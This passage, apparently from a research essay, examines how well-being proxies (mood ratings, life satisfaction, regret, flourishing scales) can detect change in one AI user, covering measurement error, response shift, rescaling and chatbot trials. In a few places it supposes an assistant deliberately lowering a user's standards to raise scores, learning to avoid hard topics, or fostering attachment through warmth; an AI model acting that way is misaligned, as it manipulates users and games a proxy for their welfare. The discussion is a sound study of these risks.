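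Even real choices wouldn't show that the lucrative job was better for the student. The student might be right to value purpose and control, might be sacrificing their own good for their family's, or might be giving money too much weight. People in the study gave both answers before the choice, so it doesn't compare what they choose with how they later feel. Mitrouchev thinks significant evidence on that comparison is still lacking. Following the same people through real decisions would show how often their earlier and later judgements disagree, but an assistant would still need a reason to favour one over the other.

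## Whether one person's score can show real change

In the invented example, the evening-course user's relationships score fell from 7 to 5. An assistant has to know whether a fall like this means that something got worse, because people often give different answers to the same question when nothing has changed. *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) describes a study in which people rated their life satisfaction at the start and end of a one-hour interview. Few lives change much in an hour, but the two ratings correlated at only 0.62.

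### Ranking people and tracking one person

A bathroom scale that is randomly off by two kilograms can still sort a crowd by weight fairly well, because people's weights differ by much more than that. But it is nearly useless for checking whether one person lost half a kilogram this week.

Questionnaires have the same problem. In the usual model, each answer is a true value plus a random error, and reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from the true values:

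reliability = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors).

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences rather than error. Between-person reliability measures this share across people, and within-person reliability measures it across one person's answers over time. Suppose the errors on a 0-to-10 satisfaction question have a variance of 1.2. If true satisfaction has a variance of 2.8 across people, between-person reliability is 2.8/(2.8 + 1.2), or 0.7. If one user's true satisfaction has a variance of only 0.4 over a year, within-person reliability is 0.4/(0.4 + 1.2), or 0.25. The errors are the same size in both cases, but there is less true variation to detect in one person's answers.

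In *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students*, Portillo-Van Diest, Mortier and colleagues (2024) asked 782 Spanish students to rate their moods up to 56 times. Between-person reliability, which describes each student's average over many prompts, was above 0.97. Within-person reliability, which describes changes from one prompt to the next, was only above 0.43. Part of the gap arises because errors largely cancel in an average. The gap was much smaller in *Social Mismatch and Affective Wellbeing*, where reliability for positive mood was 0.83 between people and 0.74 within them. A developer therefore can't infer within-person reliability from a questionnaire's advertised reliability, which is usually the between-person kind.

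### How large a change has to be

The standard error of measurement (SEM) is the typical size of the error in one answer. Researchers usually estimate it from the standard deviation (SD) of scores across people and the reliability *r*:

SEM = SD × √(1 − *r*).

A change involves two answers, each with its own error, so the standard error of the difference is √2 × SEM. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, divide a person's change by this figure to get the reliable change index:

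RCI = (later score − earlier score) / (√2 × SEM).

If nothing has really changed, the index will fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. In their example, a therapy client's score rises from 32.5 to 47.5 on a measure with an SD of 7.5 and a reliability of 0.80. The SEM is 3.35, the standard error of the difference is 4.74 and the index is 3.16, so measurement error alone is unlikely to explain the rise.

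For a single satisfaction question with a standard deviation of 2 and a reliability of 0.7, the standard error of measurement is 2 × √0.3, or 1.10. The standard error of the difference between two answers is 1.55, so a change has to exceed 1.96 × 1.55, or about 3.04 points, to count as real at the 95% level. A user who answers in whole numbers would have to change their answer by at least four points.

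If the flourishing questions in the evening-course example were equally reliable, neither change would reach the threshold. The 3-point rise in purpose would have an index of 1.94, just short. The 2-point fall in relationships would have an index of 1.29, and error alone would produce a change at least that large about one time in five. The fall is too weak as evidence to train on, but it still justifies asking the user about their friends.

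The threshold limits false alarms but is a poor guide to how many real changes the assistant will miss. If the user's true satisfaction drops by exactly 3.04 points, the recorded drop will exceed the threshold only half the time. The true drop would have to be about 4.3 points for an 80% chance of detection.

Published reliability estimates give similar thresholds. Lucas reports that he and Donnellan first estimated the reliability of single-item life satisfaction at about 0.67, using two long-running surveys that questioned the same people repeatedly. Their later analysis of four such surveys gave a figure closer to 0.75. With an SD of 2, these estimates imply thresholds of 3.2 and 2.8 points. The later estimate is higher because it used people's satisfaction with parts of their lives to separate real but temporary changes from error. Whether an assistant should count a temporary change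 as error depends on its purpose. A bad fortnight is error when judging whether a career change worked, but a developer may want to detect it after changing how the assistant talks.

A change can also pass the test because the first answer was too low. People tend to seek help when things look worst, and an unusually low answer probably contains some downward error. Jacobson and Truax give a formula for estimating the true score: *r* × score + (1 − *r*) × average, where *r* is the reliability. If a user answers 3, the population average is 7 and reliability is 0.7, the best estimate of the user's true satisfaction is 4.2. The next answer will tend to be about a point higher even if the assistant does nothing.

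Checking many scores also raises the chance of a false alarm. If six flourishing scores have independent errors and none has really changed, the chance that at least one will cross its 95% threshold is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%.

### Averaging many moods

A single mood rating is also quite noisy. Dejonckheere, Demeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the reliability of single-item momentary affective measurements in experience sampling*, measured the error by repeating a randomly chosen emotion question within the same prompt. They attributed any difference between the two answers to error, since the person's feelings had almost no time to change. m-Path's *How do you assess the reliability of single-item ratings in ESM / EMA?* describes one of their studies, in which 91 people received ten prompts a day for a week and rated 12 emotions from 0 to 100. The error was about 8 points and accounted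 for 27% of the variation in a person's ratings. The true error may be somewhat higher, because people can remember their answer from a few seconds earlier and repeat it.

An error of 8 points means that two single ratings have to differ by about 22 points before the difference stands out. Averages do much better. Suppose a user answers 50 prompts before a change and 50 after it, their answers within each period have an SD of 15, and each answer has a correlation of 0.3 with the next. Someone who is gloomy at noon is often still gloomy at two, so consecutive answers partly repeat each other. The equivalent number of independent answers is roughly

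*n* × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) = 50 × 0.7/1.3 ≈ 27,

where *n* is the number of answers and ρ is the correlation between neighboring ones. Each average then has a standard error of 15/√27, or 2.9 points, and the difference between the two periods has to exceed 1.96 × √2 × 2.9, or about 8 points.

At the 71% response rate in Schneider and colleagues' study, a user who got six prompts a day would take about 12 days to give 50 answers. The table shows the effect of collecting more answers, assuming the correlation fades steadily as the gap between prompts grows.

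| Answers in each period | Equivalent independent answers | Detectable difference (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 over 12 days | 27 | 8.0 |
| 100 over 12 days | 29 | 7.7 |
| Continuous recording for 12 days | 30 | 7.6 |
| 100 over 24 days | 54 | 5.7 |
| 200 over 48 days | 108 | 4.0 |

Keeping the same pace of prompts for twice as long helps a lot, but doubling the prompts within the same 12 days would annoy the user and gain almost nothing. Better questions wouldn't help much either, because over 50 answers a rating error of 8 points averages out to about 1.1 points. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from real ups and downs in mood.

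Longer periods eventually stop helping too, because life changes. Suppose a user's average mood varies across periods with an SD of 4 points because of deadlines, winter or a friend's visit. Even if the assistant knew two periods' averages exactly, they would have to differ by more than 11 points to stand out from this ordinary variation.

For the evening course, though, the mood record is fairly strong evidence. If the user rated all 40 sessions and 40 ordinary evenings from 0 to 10, with an SD of 1.5 and the same correlation of 0.3, a difference of 0.9 points would be distinguishable from chance variation, and the actual difference was 2 points.

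### More questions, more days

Adding questions reduces error in life satisfaction scores for the same reason that adding prompts does. If five questions had independent errors, averaging them would cut the threshold from 3.0 points to 3.0/√5, or about 1.4. *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population* found that total scores on the five-item Satisfaction With Life Scale were more stable than answers to any single item, as expected if some of the error cancels.

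Errors on the same day are rarely independent, however. A headache or an argument that morning can lower all five answers. If a third of the error variance is shared in this way, asking five questions lowers the threshold only to 2.1 points, and no number of questions can lower it below 1.75. Asking on several days is better. If errors on different days are independent, asking one question on four days before a change and four days after it would halve the original threshold to about 1.5 points.

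Researchers often judge a measure by how stable its scores are when the same people answer again. Krueger and Schkade (2007), in *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures*, had 229 women reconstruct two Wednesdays, two weeks apart. The correlation between the two dates was 0.64 for net affect (positive minus negative feeling, weighted by time), 0.59 for life satisfaction and 0.50 for the U-index. They concluded these figures were probably high enough for much research, particularly for comparing group averages, but an assistant needs to judge whether one person's score has changed.

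Over a month, people's overall ratings of their well-being were more stable than scores from a short form of day reconstruction, according to *Comparing the Reliability and Validity of Global Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Hudson, Anusic and colleagues, 2020). *A direct comparison of the temporal stability and criterion validities* (Hudson, Lucas and Donnellan, 2022) found that life satisfaction was the most stable measure over a month and that negative feelings from day reconstruction were the least stable.

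Stable scores are useful for finding out how satisfied someone generally is. They may be a disadvantage for an assistant trying to detect change, because a measure that doesn't respond to change also gives stable scores. Someone's reconstructions of two Wednesdays can differ because the measure is poor or because the days were different, and the correlation between scores on the two dates can't distinguish these explanations.

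### A test on individuals

In *Evaluating the responsiveness of the Warwick Edinburgh Mental Well-Being Scale (WEMWBS)*, Maheswaran, Weich and colleagues (2012) examined whether the questionnaire could detect change in individuals. They collected data from 12 studies of programs such as parenting courses and online therapy. Five of the studies had the detailed answers needed to estimate the questionnaire's measurement error. In those five, the standard error of measurement (SEM) was between 2.4 and 3.1 points on a scale from 14 to 70, so a person's score had to change by between 6.5 and 8.6 points to reach the 95% threshold.

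Error alone should push about 2.5% of people above this threshold. In the five studies, between 12.8% and 45.7% of participants improved by more than the threshold, so evidently not all of the change was random error. It is less clear what else the change reflects, because most of the original 15 before-and-after studies had no control group and many participants started with low scores that would tend to rise anyway. Also, only 34 of the 209 groups that had registered to use the scale replied with a description of their study, and groups with disappointing results may have been less likely to reply.

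The thresholds are also probably too low for detecting lasting change. Maheswaran and colleagues estimated reliability from how well the 14 answers agreed on one day, so a passing bad mood counts as part of the true score. In the largest study, of 1,071 parents, this gave a reliability of 0.93 and a threshold of about 8 points. An earlier study in which adults answered the scale twice found a reliability of 0.83. Combining that figure with the parents' SD of 10.4 would raise the threshold to about 12 points.

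Maheswaran and colleagues suggest that a change of only 3 points could count as important, since it exceeds one SEM in most of the studies. That is too low a threshold for one user, because someone whose well-being hadn't changed would still show a rise or fall of more than one SEM nearly half the time.

### Changes that matter

A change can be distinguishable from measurement error and still be trivial. Jacobson and Truax describe an obesity treatment after which people lose an average of two pounds. If nearly everyone loses about that much, the statistical effect is large, but few patients would be satisfied. Their standard for clinically significant change therefore also depends on where a person ends up. In their example, people with the problem average 40 and people without it average 60. The client who improved from 32.5 to 47.5 has reliably improved but hasn't recovered by that standard,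 because 47.5 is still below the halfway point of 50.

Most people who use an assistant aren't recovering from anything, so a developer can't use a cut-off between healthy and unhealthy scores to judge whether a rise from 7 to 8 was worth having. Researchers sometimes estimate the smallest important change by asking people whether they feel better and then measuring how much scores rose among those who say "a little better". Maheswaran and colleagues, who had no such answers, cite earlier research suggesting that people regard a change of half a point per question as important, which comes to 7 points over 14 questions. People can misremember how they felt before, though, and an average from other people may not fit this user. The assistant could ask the user beforehand how large a change would make the effort worthwhile.

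Many important changes are too small to detect in one person's score. Feddersen and colleagues found that unemployment lowered satisfaction by an average of 0.2 points. To detect a drop of that size in one user with the satisfaction question described above, an assistant would need about 230 independent answers before the job loss and 230 after it. Some people's satisfaction falls by much more than the average, but an assistant that took "no reliable change" to mean "no harm" would overlook most of the people whose satisfaction falls by less. It should treat a change below the threshold as inconclusive.

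### Switching the help on and off at random

Even a large and important change may have nothing to do with the assistant. A single-person randomized trial, often called an N-of-1 trial, can help separate the assistant's effect from other causes. The user gets some kind of help in randomly chosen periods and not in others.

Suppose a user wants to know whether a short planning chat with the assistant each evening improves their mood. They divide 12 weeks into six pairs and toss a coin to decide which week in each pair includes the chats. If the chats make no difference, the week with chats is equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. The chance that all six pairs favor the same option is then 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3.1%. With five pairs it would be 6.3%, so a trial that relies on this count needs at least six pairs to pass the usual 5% test.

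Without the coin toss, users would choose the chats in difficult weeks, which could make useful help look harmful. Pairing neighboring weeks also removes much of the slow drift that limits a simple before-and-after comparison. At 30 answers a week, the user would provide 180 mood ratings under each condition. By the earlier formula, that is enough to detect a difference of about 4 points out of 100.

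Such a trial works only if the effects fade when the help stops. The effects of reminders, the tone of replies and the timing of messages may fade, but a user keeps what they learned from an evening course or good advice about a marriage. If part of the benefit lasts into the weeks without help, the comparison will understate it. To reduce this problem, the user could leave a gap between periods and ignore the ratings from that gap. The measure also has to respond within a week or so, which rules out regret over a career and makes life satisfaction a poor choice.

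Dependence can bias the trial's result in the other direction. A user who has come to rely on nightly reassurance may feel miserable when it stops, which would make the reassurance look more helpful than it is. The user also knows which weeks include the help, so their expectations may affect the ratings. Nobody should run such a trial without the user's agreement, or withhold help in a crisis because a coin toss assigned no help that week.

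### How the five proxies compare

The table uses the calculations above. Its thresholds aren't strictly comparable, because an 8-point change in mood may matter more or less to a person than an 8-point change on a questionnaire.

| Proxy | How soon it could show a change | Change that stands out for one user |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary affect | About two weeks in each period | About 8 points on a 0–100 scale, with 50 answers per period |
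| Remembered experience | When the next similar episode ends | Depends on how consistently the user rates similar episodes |
| Flourishing scale | Two weeks to several months | About 8 to 12 points on the Warwick-Edinburgh scale (14–70) |
| Life satisfaction | Months or longer | About 3 points on a 0–10 scale, with one question |
| Stated regret or later approval | Weeks to years after a choice | Depends on how consistently the user answers when asked again |

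Measures of momentary affect show change fastest and most precisely, mainly because a user can answer many times. A flourishing scale with many questions is the next most precise, but its separate scores are noisier than the total because each uses fewer questions. Life satisfaction is slower to show change and, when measured with a single question, less precise. These comparisons assume that the user's answers keep the same meaning over time.

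Remembered experience is the second fastest, since a user can rate an episode as soon as it ends, but its precision is harder to judge. The colonoscopy and vacation studies compared different people, so their correlations don't measure how much one person's rating of the same trip would vary from day to day.

Regret is the slowest measure, and its precision is the least certain because the original validation of the Decision Regret Scale included no retest. The lowest reliability in that validation was 0.80. If scores had an SD of 20, that reliability would imply a threshold of about 25 points for real change, so a 15-point rise in one user's regret, from 25 to 40, could easily be error. The real threshold may be higher, because the reliability figure is based on agreement among answers given on one day and doesn't capture changes in mood between days. A developer could estimate the threshold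 by asking users about the same choice twice, a week apart, and leaving out anyone who had learned something new about the outcome in between.

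## Whether the same answer keeps its meaning over time

The calculations for the five proxies assume that a user's answer of 7 in September means the same thing as their 7 in June. If the meaning has changed, the user's life may have improved or worsened even though the score stayed the same. The meaning can change in three main ways.

Adaptation is a real change in feeling. Suppose a user moves to a flat beside a railway line, sleeps badly and lowers their answer from 7 to 5. By spring they no longer notice the trains and answer 7 again. The flat is still as noisy, but the user does feel better, so the 7 is accurate.

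A person's standards can also change. A user with a few distant friends might join a choir, make close friends there and come to expect far more from friendship. They may be no more satisfied than before, and so answer 7 both times. The second 7 is an accurate report of their satisfaction, but it hides an improvement that an objective-list theorist would count.

Finally, the person may use the numbers differently. A user feels more satisfied after a promotion, but in the new job they meet people with enviable lives and start reserving 9 and 10 for lives like those. The user still answers 7, as in September, even though they now feel more satisfied.

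Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, describe the difference between changed standards and changed numbers with two formulas. Let *c* be a person's circumstances, *a* their aspirations, *h* the satisfaction they feel and *f* the way they turn it into a number:

- Changed standards: answer = *f*(*h*(*c*, *a*))
- Changed numbers: answer = *f*(*h*(*c*), *a*)

In the first formula, wanting more makes a person less satisfied, which economists call the hedonic treadmill. In the second, the person feels just as satisfied but grades more strictly, which Prati and Senik call rescaling. Either can produce the same series of 7s, and no study has definitively distinguished between them. The well-being researcher Mark Fabian calls rescaling "scale norming", and argued in 2022 that it undermines the use of life satisfaction data for judging welfare.

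Adaptation is often incomplete. Prati and Senik point out that the paralyzed accident victims in a 1978 study by the psychologist Philip Brickman and colleagues rated themselves significantly less happy than the comparison group did, though above the middle of the scale. Many people nevertheless cite this study as evidence that accident victims soon recover their happiness.

### Response shift and the then-test

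Health researchers noticed the problem, which they call response shift, when patients with life-threatening illnesses reported a stable or improving quality of life. According to *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021), it occurs whenever a change in what the researcher wants to measure doesn't fully explain the change in scores. Researchers usually divide it into three parts.

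| Part | What changes | Example from Vanier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | The person's internal standard for the numbers | A patient rates back pain 5 out of 10. After the agony of renal colic, they rate the same back pain 3. |
| Reprioritization | How much each part of life counts | After a disabling car crash, relationships come to matter more than physical ability. |
| Reconceptualization | What the person takes the question to be about | After depression, someone counts exhaustion as part of mental health. |

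A change in priorities alone can keep a user's overall rating the same while everything they rate gets worse. Suppose a user rates work 9 and friendships 5 and counts them equally, for an overall rating of 7. A year later, they rate work 8 and friendships 4, but work now counts three times as much as friendships. The overall rating is still 7, because (3 × 8 + 4)/4 = 7.

The term "response shift" comes from a 1979 study in which Howard and colleagues evaluated a program meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet in interviews they described the program as beneficial. Howard and colleagues suggested that participants had changed their standards for what counts as dogmatic, and proposed a then-test, in which people re-rate their earlier selves after the program. If someone rated their dogmatism 4 before the program and 5 after, but now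 rates their earlier self 7, the then-test shows their dogmatism falling by 2 points instead of rising by 1.

The then-test's weakness is that it relies on memory. Vanier and colleagues describe a theory that people infer their past state from their present one and a belief about how much they must have changed. On this theory, someone who expects a program to help will remember having been worse than they were. Visser, Tishelman and colleagues (2016), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, studied how patients arrived at their answers and concluded that the then-test may just replace one set of biases with another.

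### Recorded and remembered happiness

Surveys that ask people about their past satisfaction have the same difficulty. In *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, Prati and Senik used surveys of more than 60,000 adults in four countries and found that people tended to remember being less happy than they had reported at the time. Happy people overstated how much their lives had improved, and unhappy people overstated how much theirs had declined. Prati and Senik treated the gap as a bias in memory.

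A 2026 paper explored the idea that much of the gap comes from rescaling, where people change what each point on a scale means to them. For example, Americans in 1959 rated their lives at 6.58 on the Cantril ladder, on average. In 1964, Americans rated their lives as of five years earlier at only 5.92. They may have misremembered, or each rung may have stood for a better life by 1964.

To estimate the part due to memory, Prati and Senik asked 1,647 Americans to rate their lives, and two weeks later asked them how they had rated at that earlier time. The remembered ratings were 0.12 points lower on average. Since people's scales should hardly change in two weeks, Prati and Senik attributed this to memory and the rest of the longer-term gaps to rescaling. Their model is

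answer = (satisfaction − *k*)/*d*,

where *k* shifts the scale and *d* stretches it. If *d* rises from 1 to 1.1, someone who felt and reported an 8 will report 7.3 without feeling any worse.

The corrections are large. In Ukraine, average reported life satisfaction was the same in 2023 as in 2018, despite the Russian invasion, but the corrected figure fell by about two points. If we assume that the bottom of the scale stayed fixed, Americans' average satisfaction in 2008 would have been 17.2 on the 0-to-10 scale of 1959, more than double the 1959 level. Prati and Senik regard this as an extreme case because it assumes that people didn't adapt, and they think the truth probably lies between it and the nearly flat recorded trend.

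The correction is risky for a single user. If the scale has only shifted, the corrected change is the user's answer today minus their rating today of how they were a year ago, with a small allowance for memory bias. The answer they gave a year ago cancels out, so the result depends on their memory instead. The allowance is also an average, and one person's memory may be much further off.

This also weakens some of the evidence for the method. Among 990 people in the UK, the corrected change correlated at up to 0.60 with how much better or worse people said they felt than a year before, compared with 0.34 for the change in recorded answers. But the corrected change and people's own comparison with a year before both depend on how they saw the past on the same day. Stronger evidence comes from German data, where corrected changes predicted who would marry or have a child in the following year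 better than recorded changes did.

Two other studies point to rescaling. *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports* (Kaiser, 2021) found that events usually move people's scales in the same direction as their satisfaction, with especially strong effects for unemployment and widowhood. Someone who loses a job may therefore report a higher score than they once would have for the same level of satisfaction, which hides part of the harm. This study also relied on memories, but *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox* (Harrison) did not. It used German data from 1991 to 2022 and found that the average effect of five major life events on reported satisfaction had shrunk by about 35%, as one would expect if the scale had stretched. It's also possible that these events now affect people less.

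People notice some of these changes. When Prati and Senik asked Americans about the previous five years, 42% said their idea of the best possible life had risen and 20% said it had fallen. 30% reported no change at either end of the scale.

### Are the steps between the numbers equal?

Even if a user's scale never changes, averages of their answers can mislead. Suppose a user answers 7 every month for half a year, then alternates between 9 and 4 for the next half-year. The average falls from 7 to 6.5. But if the steps from 7 to 8 and from 8 to 9 each represent two units of satisfaction and every other step represents one, the good months are 4 units better than before and the bad months are 3 units worse, so the user was more satisfied on average in the second half-year.

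Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that this kind of problem affects nearly all comparisons of average happiness. An answer such as "pretty happy" covers a range of feelings, so a researcher comparing averages has to assume how feelings are distributed. If one group has more people at both extremes than another, the researcher can reverse which group has the higher average by stretching the scale, without changing the order of feelings. In large samples, the estimated distributions almost always differ in this way. In an earlier version of the paper, Bond and Lang show that whether men have become happier relative to women depends on whether happiness has a normal or a log-normal distribution, which has a longer upper tail.

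One reply is that people's ratings predict what they do. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) used about 700,000 observations from Germany, the UK and Australia. The lower people rated their jobs, partners or neighborhoods, the more likely they were to leave them later, and the relationship was close to a straight line. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* reports that people who rated their jobs 6 out of 7 had a 10% chance of quitting. This is good evidence that the ratings aren't arbitrary. But to conclude that the steps between ratings are equal, we would have to assume that the chance of leaving rises evenly with dissatisfaction. Nobody can check that assumption without already having a scale for dissatisfaction.

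Another reply is to ask how unequal the steps would have to be. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measure this with

*C* = √(variance of the steps / largest possible variance),

which is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole scale. They estimated *C* for 1,268 people in the UK in four ways. In one, people rated their height from 0 to 10 and later gave it in feet and inches. The estimates were between 0.105 and 0.151, so people's steps were only mildly unequal, though the methods disagreed about which steps were larger.

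Kaiser and Lepinteur then reanalyzed published well-being research and found that departures below 0.15 could reverse the direction of about 20% of results. Allowing steps to be unequal by any amount raised this to about 60%. Results with strong statistical support were much harder to reverse. Relative sizes were far less robust. For example, the estimated income needed to make up for unemployment could change tenfold under mild departures.

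Doubling two of the ten steps, as in the example of the alternating user, gives a *C* of 0.11. That is an ordinary amount of inequality by these estimates, so an assistant shouldn't conclude from the averages that the user's second half-year was worse. Medians avoid this problem because they depend only on order, but they don't reflect how bad the worst months were.

### What comparing a person with themselves removes

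People also differ in how they use a scale. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) measured this with calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. The 3,358 online participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to judge things like the darkness of a circle. They also rated vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented people's lives.

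Participants who gave higher numbers on these questions also tended to rate their own well-being higher, and those who used more of the scale on these questions also used more of it when rating their well-being. After Benjamin and colleagues accounted for random error and differences in how people used the scale, the variance in well-being between people fell by more than half.

An assistant that compares a user only with that user's own past avoids some of these problems.

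| Problem | Effect when comparing two people | Effect when comparing one person over time |
|---|---|---|
| Someone always gives higher numbers | Makes them look better off | Cancels out |
| Someone always uses more of the scale | Exaggerates differences | Exaggerates the size of changes but not their direction |
| The steps are unequal | Can reverse a difference in averages | Can reverse a change in averages, but not a change from one answer to another |
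| Someone's use of the scale drifts | Biases the comparison | Biases the comparison |

The way people use a response scale may drift fairly quickly. Benjamin and colleagues questioned people again, typically seven weeks later. Nearly 90% of the variance in how widely people spread their answers had persisted, but only about half of the variance in how high they set them.

Unequal steps also remain a problem for training, because rewarding an assistant for each point gained relies on the kind of size comparison that Kaiser and Lepinteur found unreliable.

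### When the assistant changes the scale

An assistant that talks with a user every day could itself change what the user's answers mean. Describing how other people live might raise the user's idea of a 10. Asking about purpose every evening might make purpose count for more, and explaining emotional neglect might change what the user means by a good relationship. A user who learns to recognize a one-sided friendship could rate their relationships lower just as they start to improve them, much as Howard's participants rated themselves more dogmatic. An assistant could also deliberately lower a user's standards to raise the score. These are predictions from research on illness, training programs and surveys, and that research doesn't show how large a daily chatbot's effect would be.

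The assistant could check whether the user's use of the scale has drifted by having them re-rate something that stays the same. A reader commenting on *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time* suggested asking people how satisfied Jane Eyre is with her life, since the novel never changes. The assistant could have the user rate ten short vignettes in September and the same ten in June. If the vignette ratings fall by a point on average while the user's rating of their own life stays at 7, their life in June might be about an 8 on September's scale. With ten vignettes, a one-point fall would be just large enough to distinguish from random error, if each rating is as reliable as the satisfaction question discussed earlier and the errors are independent.

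The pattern of changes can help identify the cause. If the ratings of all ten vignettes fall by about the same amount, the user is probably grading more strictly. If ratings fall for successful but lonely characters and rise for sociable, low-paid ones, the user's priorities have probably changed. If the vignette ratings stay the same while the user's own rating recovers from 5 to 7, as it did for the user beside the railway, adaptation is more likely.

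Deaton and others have pointed out that people fill in missing details in vignettes, often from their own circumstances, and differ in how much they empathize with the character. Comparing a user with themselves removes the part of these differences that stays constant, but a user who divorces in March may read a divorced character's story differently in June. Circles avoid this problem, but they can't show whether the user's standards for a good life have changed. Benjamin and colleagues warn that corrections for a single person are biased and noisy when they rely on only a few calibration questions.

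Users could supply their own anchors instead. A commenter on Fabian's newsletter recommends a method that Bernheim and colleagues published in 2006, in which people recall the best and worst moments of their lives and place their present well-being between them. An assistant could save the user's descriptions of those moments and show them before each rating, so that the user always rates their life against the same two moments. If the user says the old best moment no longer seems like a 10, the assistant can ask what has changed and whether the user would rather judge the past year by the old standard or the new one.

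## What different measures say about the same AI use

Most of the evidence so far comes from surveys, hospitals and vacations. Since 2025, researchers have also run randomized trials in which people talk to a chatbot or stop using one, and answer several kinds of questions about how they are doing. These trials can show whether developers who chose different proxies would judge the same AI use differently.

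### Advice that people follow and praise

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Each participant first chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to nine groups. Eight groups discussed a personal issue within their chosen topic with versions of the chatbot given different instructions, and the ninth chatted about hobbies or interests. A filter replaced any reply that a second model flagged as harmful.

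Participants completed questionnaires before the conversation, right after it and two to three weeks later, when about 95% of them returned. The researchers combined ten questionnaires, including ones on depression, anxiety and mood, into one well-being score.

| Measure | When | Personal advice | Hobbies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed the chatbot's advice | 2–3 weeks | 75.6% | 59.5% |
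| Well-being score, compared with the hobby group | At once | −0.09 (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03) | – |
| Well-being score, compared with the hobby group | 2–3 weeks | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) | – |
| Extra benefit reported by people who followed the advice (5-point scale) | 2–3 weeks | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The last row comes from the question "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" In the advice groups, people who had followed the advice gave ratings about a point higher than people who hadn't, which is a large difference on a 5-point scale. The difference was almost exactly the same in the hobby group, and the average rating didn't differ detectably between advice and hobbies. A developer who saw only the advice groups' answers would miss this comparison and probably conclude that the advice worked.

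The reported benefit may still be real. At the follow-up, the well-being scores of people who followed the suggestions had also risen more than other people's, by 0.11 in the advice groups and 0.17 in the hobby group. Acting on a suggestion may help people whether it's about their marriage or their garden. But the researchers couldn't randomize who followed the advice, and people who are ready to change something may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better three weeks later. Luettgau and colleagues also point out that some people may report following the advice and feeling better because they think the researchers expect it.

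Reported benefit is therefore weak evidence that a particular piece of advice was good. An assistant with one user has no hobby group to compare with, so it learns little if the user says after a month that its advice helped. The user might have said the same after taking up a suggestion from a chat about gardening. The user's answer also depends on how persuasive the assistant is. If following advice itself raises the rating, getting 16 more people in 100 to follow it would raise the average by about 0.16 points, whether the advice was good or bad.

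Everyone in the trial talked to GPT-4o, so it can't show whether talking to it was better than not talking to it. It does show that one person's record can be misleading. On short tests for depression and anxiety, roughly 6–8% of participants in each group got clearly worse between the first session and the follow-up. An assistant that tracked only its own users might attribute these declines to its advice, but the rate was about the same among people who had discussed hobbies.

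Giving the chatbot a participant's personal details made a small difference. Participants followed personalized advice slightly more often than advice without personalization (77.7% against 73.6%), and their well-being at the follow-up was 0.05 higher. It was still no higher than in the hobby group. A developer who compared only the two kinds of advice would correctly count personalization as a gain, but could easily mistake that for evidence that the advice itself improved people's lives.

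### Happier than after what?

Another experiment measured momentary affect and found a more favorable result. It had 334 people talk with a chatbot and 193 write journal entries on the same randomly assigned topics, then asked everyone to rate how happy they felt. The chatbot users reported feeling happier afterwards, especially when the topic was negative, such as depression or guilt. The chatbot's replies reflected the user's tone but were consistently a little more positive, and people discussing negative topics gradually moved toward the chatbot's tone.

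Luettgau and colleagues also measured people right after a conversation and found that personal advice left them slightly worse off. The results are compatible because one study compares a chatbot with a journal and the other compares two subjects of conversation. Talking about guilt with a cheerful chatbot may feel better than writing about it alone but worse than talking about model trains. An assistant that records a user's mood after each conversation will likewise record lower moods after hard subjects, and if it treats them as failures, it will learn to avoid those subjects.

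Neither result shows how long the mood lasts. In the advice trial, the difference had disappeared within three weeks, and the journaling comparison measured happiness only right after the conversation.

### A month with a friendly chatbot

The clearest disagreement between proxies comes from a trial that used many of them on the same people. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbot was Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers made it warmer or colder by adding a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. The warm versions joked, claimed feelings and took an interest in the user as a friend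 might, while the cold ones behaved more like tools. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five warmth settings and to conversations about either emotional subjects or UK politics.

Participants rated the chatbot after every conversation. In the first session, they found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because people had grown a little tired of the warm versions and liked the cold ones more than at first. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two at any time.

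Attachment, by contrast, grew over the month. Each week, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Sadness was 6 points higher with the warm versions, and it rose in every group, but faster in the warm ones. People who had used the warm versions were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Meanwhile, their sense that the chatbot understood them declined. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern familiar from research on addiction.

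The comparison with addiction needs some caution. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people can be sad to see a pleasant routine end without depending on it. The researchers also looked at each person's trends and found that 23% came to want the chatbot more and like it less. But each person gave only four weekly answers about sadness, and about a quarter of people would fall into that group if both trends were pure chance. The randomized comparison is better evidence. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern.

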